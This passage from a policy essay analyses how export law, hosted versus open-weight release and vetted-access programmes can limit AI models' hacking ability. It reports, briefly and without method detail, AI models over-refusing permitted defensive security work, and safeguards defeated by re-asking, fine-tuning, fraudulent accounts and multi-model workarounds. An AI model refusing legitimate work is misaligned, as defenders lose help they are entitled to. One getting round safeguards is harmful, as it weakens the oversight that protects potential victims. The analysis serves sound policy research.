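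Moonshot made the cuts late in the model's development. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Leaving out security material from the beginning might weaken the skill further. But the model might also write less secure code because, as the signatories of the June open letter pointed out, a model has to recognise insecure code to avoid writing it.

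The released model still programs very well. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. If programming and hacking were separate skills, Moonshot should have been able to remove much more of the model's hacking ability while preserving its programming ability.

Moonshot aimed only to keep its open-weight release from extending the limits of hacking ability, and it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Leaving some material out of training helped with that aim but kept little from attackers. They can download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher, or train K3.1 Pro further on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

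This difference makes control harder, because officials could ask a company to remove an attack from a product, but they can only ask an AI developer for a model that is somewhat worse at attacking. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison, with and without security data, which would at least show how much removing that data achieves.

### What export law can do about general models

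Export law also depends heavily on purpose. Kolja Brockmann explains in an analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that existing controls can cover a model as software or as technology. A model can count as software if a control list describes it by technical parameters, or if the developer "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. It can count as technology if it contains information "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that the list controls.

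Brockmann suggests looking for signs of a model's purpose in how its developer built it. Basic learning algorithms reveal little because they have so many uses. Training data reveals more once someone has selected and labelled it for a particular task. This approach suits arms manufacturers because they often prepare their own data, which lets an official see whether the model was meant for a controlled weapon.

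Moonshot's two versions show that judging a model by its purpose is a poor way to control hacking ability. The uncut version was trained on security tasks, so officials would have more reason to control it than the released version. Yet the released version solved almost nine-tenths as many of the exploit tasks. A developer could therefore remove the evidence of purpose from a model's training data while keeping most of the model's ability. A small model specially trained for hacking might also need a licence when a much more capable general model did not.

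In SIPRI's analysis, Brockmann writes that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Even a clearly controlled model leaves the country as a data transfer that customs officers don't see, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

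Export law is more useful when officials know what the recipient intends to do. Catch-all powers already apply to unlisted models meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Treaties also specify when to refuse exports for those three kinds of weapon. But states have not agreed on which other military and security uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify especially strict controls.

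Brockmann therefore wants governments to name the uses that should trigger a licence, publish their interpretations of "required" and "specially designed", and consider new list entries for particular technologies such as facial recognition. Brockmann also suggests extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 letter relied partly on such a power, but he applied it to foreign users everywhere, including in allied countries. Brockmann's proposal would support a much narrower order.

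### Form of supply

The maker of a hacking tool loses most control over it once a customer has a copy, though spyware customers usually still want the supplier's updates and technical help. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw access. In June, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

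The speed of that shutdown is good evidence that hosted models are more controllable than any earlier software. Other online services are just as easy to switch off, but customers usually received copies of the software that export officials worried about most, from encryption programs to spyware. The developer of a hosted model also has many options short of a shutdown. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists detecting misuse, improving safeguards after someone defeats them, deciding who gets access and withdrawing the model. The institute warns that a developer permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights.

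The safeguards that remain are weak. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Someone with the weights can also train a model to stop refusing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

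Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and were comparing their company's model with a competitor's. Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed, as Amazon showed with Fable 5. But Anthropic could respond with a new classifier that covered all users, whereas Z.ai cannot change the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

Unlike most hacking tools, a large open-weight model needs powerful hardware. But attackers can rent that hardware, and running the model can be cheap. AISI estimated that a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for two older Claude models, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

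Hosting has limits as a means of control. Withdrawing a model doesn't recall the exploits it has already written. Hosting also gives control first to the developer, so a government needs the developer's cooperation or a law that clearly covers online use. Export law is unclear about who the exporter is when a person in China gets controlled information from an American model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the exporter is most plausibly the company that developed the model and gave the user access. That company often can't tell who or where the user is, because people can hide both.

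Overall, this difference makes hosted models easier to control than intrusion software. It does nothing for open-weight models after release.

### The encryption precedent

*From PGP to Mythos*, a TechCrunch article from June 2026, argues from thirty years of failed software controls that controls on AI will fail too. PGP is a program for encrypting email that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad and scan back into a computer.

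Companies obeyed the export rules more than individuals did. Browser makers sold foreign customers versions with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used workstations to find one such key by trial and error in eight days. Honest foreign customers therefore had weak protection, while anyone determined to use strong encryption could get PGP. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

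Whether the controls on encryption failed depends on their purpose. They delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which helped agencies that wanted to read foreign communications. A similar delay would be less useful for hacking models, because a control on them needs to stop the minority of users who mean harm, and those users are the most likely to look for a way around it.

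The precedent fits open-weight models closely but closed models poorly. Once the weights are public, people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP, and law-abiding companies bear most of the burden of any restriction. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but recreating a closed frontier model requires training it on a huge number of chips. The loophole of exporting software as a printed book is also gone in practice, because the 2.8 trillion parameters of a model like Kimi K3 would fill more than a billion pages. As long as a developer keeps the weights private and secure, thirty years of failure to control copied software is weak evidence that a control on its model will fail.

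### Suppliers

The most capable AI models come from a few companies, several of which the US government can regulate directly, whereas spyware makers are numerous and mostly outside the United States. This makes AI models easier to control, but only until a company outside US jurisdiction publishes one that is just as good.

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. AISI did much the same with its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many hacking tests. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests of various abilities,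 eight of which have private questions.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability of Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model | 177 days |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months on single tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
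| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking ability than in general ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. But in a British and American government test of hacking ability, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The larger gap on private tests also suggests that public scores may overstate the ability of open-weight models.

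It is less certain whether the gap is steadily narrowing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's later estimate is close to the upper end of AISI's new range, but the two used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts the gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which does not suggest steady narrowing either.

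A control on a fixed level of ability can keep it from attackers for about

L = G − d,

where G is the time between the first public closed model at that level and the first open-weight one, and d is the time the government takes to put the control into force. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's index was higher than Fable 5's, and its weights came out 148 days later. The June order took effect after three days, so it could have withheld that level of general ability for up to 145 days if Lutnick had not lifted it. If BIS had instead proposed a rule on the day of release and allowed two months for comments, fewer than 90 days would have remained, even with no time to consider the comments. The Wassenaar states took four years to repair their 2013 text. At that speed, they would be listing abilities that people had been downloading for years.

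A short gap therefore pushes governments towards sudden orders like the one against Anthropic, which was heavily criticised for its secrecy and lack of process. They could instead restrict each new leading model for a few months, under rules written beforehand. This control would not expire when open-weight models reached a certain level, because the level would keep rising. It would only keep attackers some months behind, so its benefit would depend on what defenders repaired in that time. AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders could have longer if the control began before public release because, as Raschka notes, developers may reach a given score earlier with private models.

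An American rule against publishing weights would not add much delay. It could stop Amazon from releasing a model like Ergo, but the leading Chinese model was about three months ahead of Ergo in December. American developers would lose business, and attackers would still have the better model. A longer delay would require cooperation from China, or from Chinese companies that choose to hold back, as Moonshot did to a small extent.

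### Skill

Hacking Team's police customers did not need to know how to write exploits, because they paid a company that knew how. Penetration testing products work best for people who already understand the systems they are attacking. In both cases, much of the danger depended on a few skilled people.

A capable model supplies part of this skill itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined what was new about Anthropic's Mythos models, separating finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, Mythos Preview was ahead of the earlier trend by a rough estimate of seven months, with a range of 3 to 13 months. Earlier models could rarely get a program to run an attacker's code, but Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw.

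The evidence that the models had become much better at finding flaws was weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the models, so people may simply have searched much more. Epoch AI concluded that the practical improvement was probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of which flaws mattered. These save time for experts, who are scarce among both attackers and defenders.

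Four months after Mythos Preview appeared, a model with similar skill was available to download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaw from each fix and built an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

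The experiment shows a model doing the part of the work that used to need a specialist. It also gives defenders a practical reason to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. It does not show that a beginner could run a criminal campaign, because experienced researchers chose the target and set up the model, and a criminal would still have to lure victims and make use of what is stolen.

AI models are harder to control than intrusion software because they supply skill as well as tools. When a spyware console or an exploit toolkit evaded the 2013 controls, a shortage of skilled operators could still limit the damage. An open-weight model provides much of that skill, and its users need no continuing help from a supplier that a government could regulate. Governments can still regulate the developer of a hosted model, because users depend on the developer for every answer. The same skill also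 helps volunteer maintainers who cannot afford a security team, so a broad restriction would deprive people with little expertise of more than the 2013 controls did.

### Speech

The 2015 proposal alarmed researchers partly because it covered what they said to one another, such as a professor's lesson for a foreign student. A control on model weights does not restrict those exchanges. Even the June 2026 order, which covered conversations with Fable 5, did not stop researchers from discussing exploits with each other or publishing them.

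A control on a model's answers would come much closer to the 2015 text. Just Security argues that existing export rules already cover some answers, because the rules define controlled information by its content, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on arms export rules, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the result is stronger evidence of legal risk than of danger.

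Published information is exempt from export controls, but a model's answer to one user does not automatically count as published. This recreates an oddity of the 2015 proposal. A researcher could publish an exploit method without a licence, but if a model worked out the same method for a foreign user before it was published, the answer might count as a release of controlled technology.

Wassenaar's 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure should cover a foreign user who is responsible for fixing the flaw, but a model can't reliably verify a user's job or purpose from a conversation. A professor making the same judgement about a student in 2015 knew the student, whereas an AI company has to make it about people it has never met, and about too many of them to consult a lawyer each time.

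Just Security describes the resulting choice for developers. They can try to classify every answer, which current systems do unreliably; block whole subjects, which would make the models much less useful; or answer and risk breaking the law. The article recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and considering what foreign models can already provide. For developers' foreign employees, it suggests the access plans and activity logs that universities and defence contractors already use for controlled research.

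The encryption dispute also produced the best-known argument that software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that its source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could settle the question.

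Bernstein's argument is harder to make for model weights. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way. The argument applies more naturally to a model's answers, which people read and learn from. A government that wants to interfere with speech as little as possible therefore has good reason to control unpublished weights instead of answers. It has to do so before the weights are released, because afterwards anyone can have a copy.

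## Can exemptions and vetted access keep defenders supplied?

Vetted access can keep most defenders supplied for everyday work, but it serves independent researchers and small firms less well when they need help with attack techniques. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes, giving their models' strongest cyber abilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. A single approval covers all of a customer's later questions, so vetting causes far less delay than requiring a licence for each export. But the companies decide whom to refuse, and applicants have little chance to challenge a refusal.

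### From exemption to approval

Defenders could decide for themselves whether they qualified for the 2017 exemptions and the American licence exception of 2021. A researcher could explain a flaw to the company fixing it without asking permission, but risked a penalty if they misjudged the rules.

The developer of a hosted model has to decide, often within seconds, whether to answer a stranger. A software library maintainer and an attacker can send identical requests, so the developer looks for evidence outside the conversation, such as a passport, an employer or a record of published work.

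Vetting can turn a harmful restriction into a useful one. In the earlier example, a restriction blocks a quarter of attackers' use and all of defenders' use. Attackers then exploit one fewer flaw each month, but defenders prevent 1.4 fewer exploits. If vetting restores more than about 29% of defenders' use and admits no attackers, the defenders' loss falls below one exploit a month, and the restriction does more good than harm.

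### What the companies check and unlock

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI added new levels to a wider programme for verified users, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI challenges Anthropic's strategy*.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer several levels of access. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's guide to its programme, Daybreak.

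| Level | Who may apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and validating flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
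| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, code review and checking repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |

An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks, control its staff's devices and prove that it does this kind of work. A testing firm can prove this with a recent public credit for finding a flaw or a recognised accreditation.

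OpenAI also checks individuals' identity and requires them to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is signing in. The key makes a stolen password much less useful to an attacker.

Individuals can now get looser safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company once limited to a few dozen organisations. OpenAI is stricter with its strongest general models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Daybreak Red. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Even an organisation with Daybreak Red needs separate approval to use that model.

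A user's level of access can matter more than whether they have any approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions of an OpenAI model answered requests about advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Version, August 2026 | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
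| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red | 95% |

Out of 200 such requests, a Daybreak Blue user would have got one more answer than someone with no approval, and a GPT-5.6-Cyber user would have got 187 more. These were requests for help with attack techniques, so the test doesn't measure how well Daybreak Blue serves people who analyse malware or review code. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* said that the programme's lower level could handle the "vast majority" of legitimate defensive work. That claim and the test result can both be true, but a defender whose work falls outside that majority gains very little from the lower level.

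Refused applicants can still use the ordinary models. Anthropic gives people who apply for a higher level of access any lower level they qualify for, and lets those it refuses reapply after seven days. OpenAI sometimes lets applicants retry the identity check. If that fails, its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

### The government's part in choosing partners

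Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, a developer that joins a voluntary process can give the government a preview of a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose which trusted partners receive it early. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's release of 26 June resembled this arrangement, although the agencies still had five weeks to design it. According to Mayer Brown, the company showed its new model to the government and, at the government's request, limited the first release to a few partners whose involvement it had disclosed to officials. It is unclear from the company's statement how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

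Staged release continued in some form after the agencies' 1 August deadline. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay of a few days does little harm to other defenders, but Astra's strongest cyber abilities stayed with a small group of testers.

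US officials still help choose who gets Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest level. According to the October edition of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government, and the two are working to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad. Anthropic did not connect these reviews with the executive order, and they may result as much from the promises it made to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June.

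Officials may know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out, such as links with a foreign intelligence service. That is a good reason to involve them in deciding who may rehearse attacks on a power grid. But when the government and the developer choose together, they can also favour organisations they already know. Members of Project Glasswing moved to Anthropic's highest access level without a new review for current models, while newcomers must go through a review with no target date.

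For most other users, the companies decide who gets access. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controlling how people use models, instead of who holds the technology, makes developers the gatekeepers. They know their models better than officials do, but they have commercial reasons to admit some customers and turn others away.

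### How the objectors of 2015 would fare

Suppose the researcher who found the browser flaw works alone. Anthropic's Defense Access includes "vulnerability triage and validation", but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. Often the only convincing way to validate a flaw is to exploit it. In 2015 BIS drew a similar line between explaining what causes a crash and explaining how to exploit it, and researchers found that line hard to apply. A misjudgement now leads to a blocked request rather than a possible felony, and the researcher can still write the exploit by hand.

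If the researcher works at a university and supervises the student from India, the university can apply as an organisation. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users with Defense Access, and neither company lists American citizenship as a requirement. The student is therefore better off than under the 2015 proposal, which would have treated some of their lessons as exports to India.

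A student who applies alone may have little to show beyond an identity document. AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher whom Anthropic blocked one morning and approved that afternoon, had the impression that early approvals favoured people with published findings or conference talks and a link to a known organisation. Anthropic now asks individuals to verify their identity and describe their security work. A beginner can do both, but Anthropic does not explain how it weighs the description.

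Where an applicant lives may matter more than citizenship. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In October Anthropic listed the legal environment among its access criteria, along with the risk that someone could divert a model's abilities or compel an organisation to share its access. These concerns are reasonable, but they could exclude an honest security team because of laws it cannot change.

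Volunteers who maintain open-source software have gained the most since the spring. In May, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported that they were still excluded from both companies' restricted programmes, along with independent researchers and mid-sized security vendors. Anthropic now lists open-source maintainers as eligible for Defense Access. The company says maintainers do not need approval to look for and repair flaws in their own libraries, because its ordinary models allow that.

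Small security firms abroad face more obstacles. A testing firm without an accreditation, a recent credit for finding a flaw or similar proof can still get Red Team Access from Anthropic if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and has evidence of recent client work. A new two-person firm may therefore have to build its business before it can use the model. Work for clients also requires separate approval for each service.

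OpenAI expects many smaller organisations to benefit from its cyber models through large suppliers. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners that may use the models in products and services for customers. Customers do not get direct access. This arrangement suits a hospital with no security staff, but it is much less attractive to a small testing firm that competes with Accenture. Unless OpenAI also admits the firm as a partner, Accenture can serve clients with a model that the firm cannot use.

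### Delays and wrong refusals

There is not enough public evidence to say how often the programmes turn away genuine defenders. The companies' guides for applicants do not give the number of applications, approvals or mistaken refusals. In July, Anthropic admitted in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to decline some eligible applicants, and it offered an appeal form.

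Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days in July and within seven in early October. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but says that high demand is making the longer reviews overrun. Even a month would be shorter than the six months Symantec said it needed to prepare one export licence application, but a defender in the middle of an attack may need an answer that day.

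Applicants' experiences vary widely. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting Anthropic's approval a few days after applying. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another researcher reports that Anthropic approved them instantly but OpenAI turned them down, even though its identity check had succeeded. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a bug bounty hunter, reports an identity check that kept failing and restarting. Another user replied that the check had worked on an iPhone or iPad after trouble on Windows and Android. These complaints cannot show how common the problem is, because people who get through easily have less reason to post on a support forum.

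Defenders can lose vetted access without having done anything wrong. In one larger failure that OpenAI has confirmed, the company removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and called this "our error", but those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

The safeguards can also stop people whose work should not need approval. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for simple security improvements in a product they were responsible for. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards halted the work. By Anthropic's description, the ordinary models should handle this kind of job. One blog post cannot show how often the safeguards block such work, but Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high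 refusal rates.

TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing some security vendors to combine several models and run open-weight ones on their own machines. This keeps defenders supplied, but it gives up some of the oversight that made hosted models easier to control.

The companies could settle much of this by publishing the number of applications and approvals, the usual wait, and the share of refused applicants who are later approved, with separate figures for individuals, small firms and each region. They could do this without revealing how they detect impostors.

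### Privacy and cost

Techtipsy objected to the application as well as to the block. Getting permission to protect a service the engineer already ran meant waiting several business days, handing over a passport or identity card, and giving up any exemption from Anthropic's data retention.

The retention rule may be the most serious of these for a security team. The team's conversations with a model can contain private source code and unfixed flaws, so anyone who stole the stored conversations would learn where to attack. Independent researchers may also have promised a client confidentiality, as Bratus's group had when it studied devices for electricity networks.

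Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse. Without it, the company would find it harder to notice if an approved user began attacking strangers or had their account stolen. Anthropic keeps no data from some organisations that already have an exemption, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Individuals have no such option yet.

The direct costs are modest for a company but may put off a volunteer. Both programmes require individuals to have a paid plan, and OpenAI's members also need the security key. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Open-source maintainers and nonprofits can also ask for credits through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though they are not guaranteed to get any.

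### Should checks follow the user across borders?

Spyware sellers got around controls by setting up companies in other countries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) argues that AI policy is making the same mistake as spyware controls by restricting named companies and countries. It cites QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company that used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers when export controls hindered it.

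For its AI example, the article cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not stop their subsidiaries from buying the services. The Atlantic Council therefore wants AI companies to find out who owns their business customers and resellers. It also wants officials to track the officers and owners of restricted companies when they turn up at new ones, and to screen investment in offensive AI.

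The comparison is useful, but QuaDream was a seller avoiding the rule to reach its customers. In the AI cases, the buyers are the ones avoiding it, and the seller may want to keep them out. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through nearly 29 million exchanges. Unlike a spyware company, which had strong reasons not to ask questions, a developer in that position has its own reasons to check customers.

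Identity checks would make a scheme on that scale much harder, because each account would need a convincing document and perhaps a live face scan. They would do less against a properly registered subsidiary that uses its real name, which is why the Atlantic Council's proposal on ownership matters. But no developer can investigate the owners behind hundreds of millions of ordinary accounts. The checks make most sense for large business customers, resellers and people who want looser safeguards.

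They also need limits to avoid harming the foreign researchers who objected in 2015. The Atlantic Council proposes tracking officers, controlling owners and others named on a restricted list. Extending that to everyone who once worked for a listed company would exclude many engineers with no connection to its government.

### Alternatives to relying on the companies

Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could publish a temporary classification for dangerous models once it identifies the technical features that concern it. American export rules already have a temporary category for this purpose, the 0Y521 series. Publishing the classification would let every developer see where the threshold lies, which the private letter to Anthropic did not. A temporary classification would also be less likely than the 2013 entries to leave faulty wording in place for years.

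A BIS classification would repeat the overbreadth of 2015 if the features BIS chose described general programming skill. BIS would also have to decide which exceptions to allow, and removing exceptions caused much of the damage in 2015. A classification with no exception for vetted defenders could shut out the same people as the June order, though it would give them better notice.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to items already subject to its rules. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. It would avoid the kind of drift seen in June, because Congress would have given BIS that power openly. The bill might also help against spyware that a seller runs on its own servers.

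A power to control remote access could be as broad as the deemed export rule that alarmed companies in 2015. Mayer Brown warned that if BIS applied the June letter's reasoning more widely, it could treat cloud-based tools that find software flaws the same way. A consultant who tests a foreign client's network from home might then need a licence. Congress could protect that work by writing exemptions for defenders into the act, instead of leaving BIS to add them after a backlash.

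Controls on particular users avoid the hardest problem of 2015, which was defining dangerous software. BIS could have used the military intelligence power that Lutnick cited in June to bar only military intelligence users and the companies they control from Fable 5, without restricting an Indian student or a Canadian company. Human rights groups wanted a similar focus on the buyer in 2015.

The groups also saw that a state can buy through a company it controls. Closing that gap requires the ownership checks the Atlantic Council recommends, which bring back some of the compliance costs of 2015. Large companies can afford these costs more easily than small ones. If a developer cannot tell which users an order covers, it may cut off everyone, as Anthropic did.

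Prosecution puts the least burden on defenders, because it needs no definition of a dangerous model or exploit. Trump's June executive order singled out three federal statutes, which cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Using a forged passport to get vetted access could count as identity fraud.

Some researchers would still face the uncertainty of 2015. The researcher with the browser flaw is fairly safe while testing a private copy, but a volunteer who probes a hospital's live website without permission could break the same law as a criminal, even if they intend to report what they find. Prosecution also does little to stop military intelligence services, because their officers are unlikely ever to appear in an American court.
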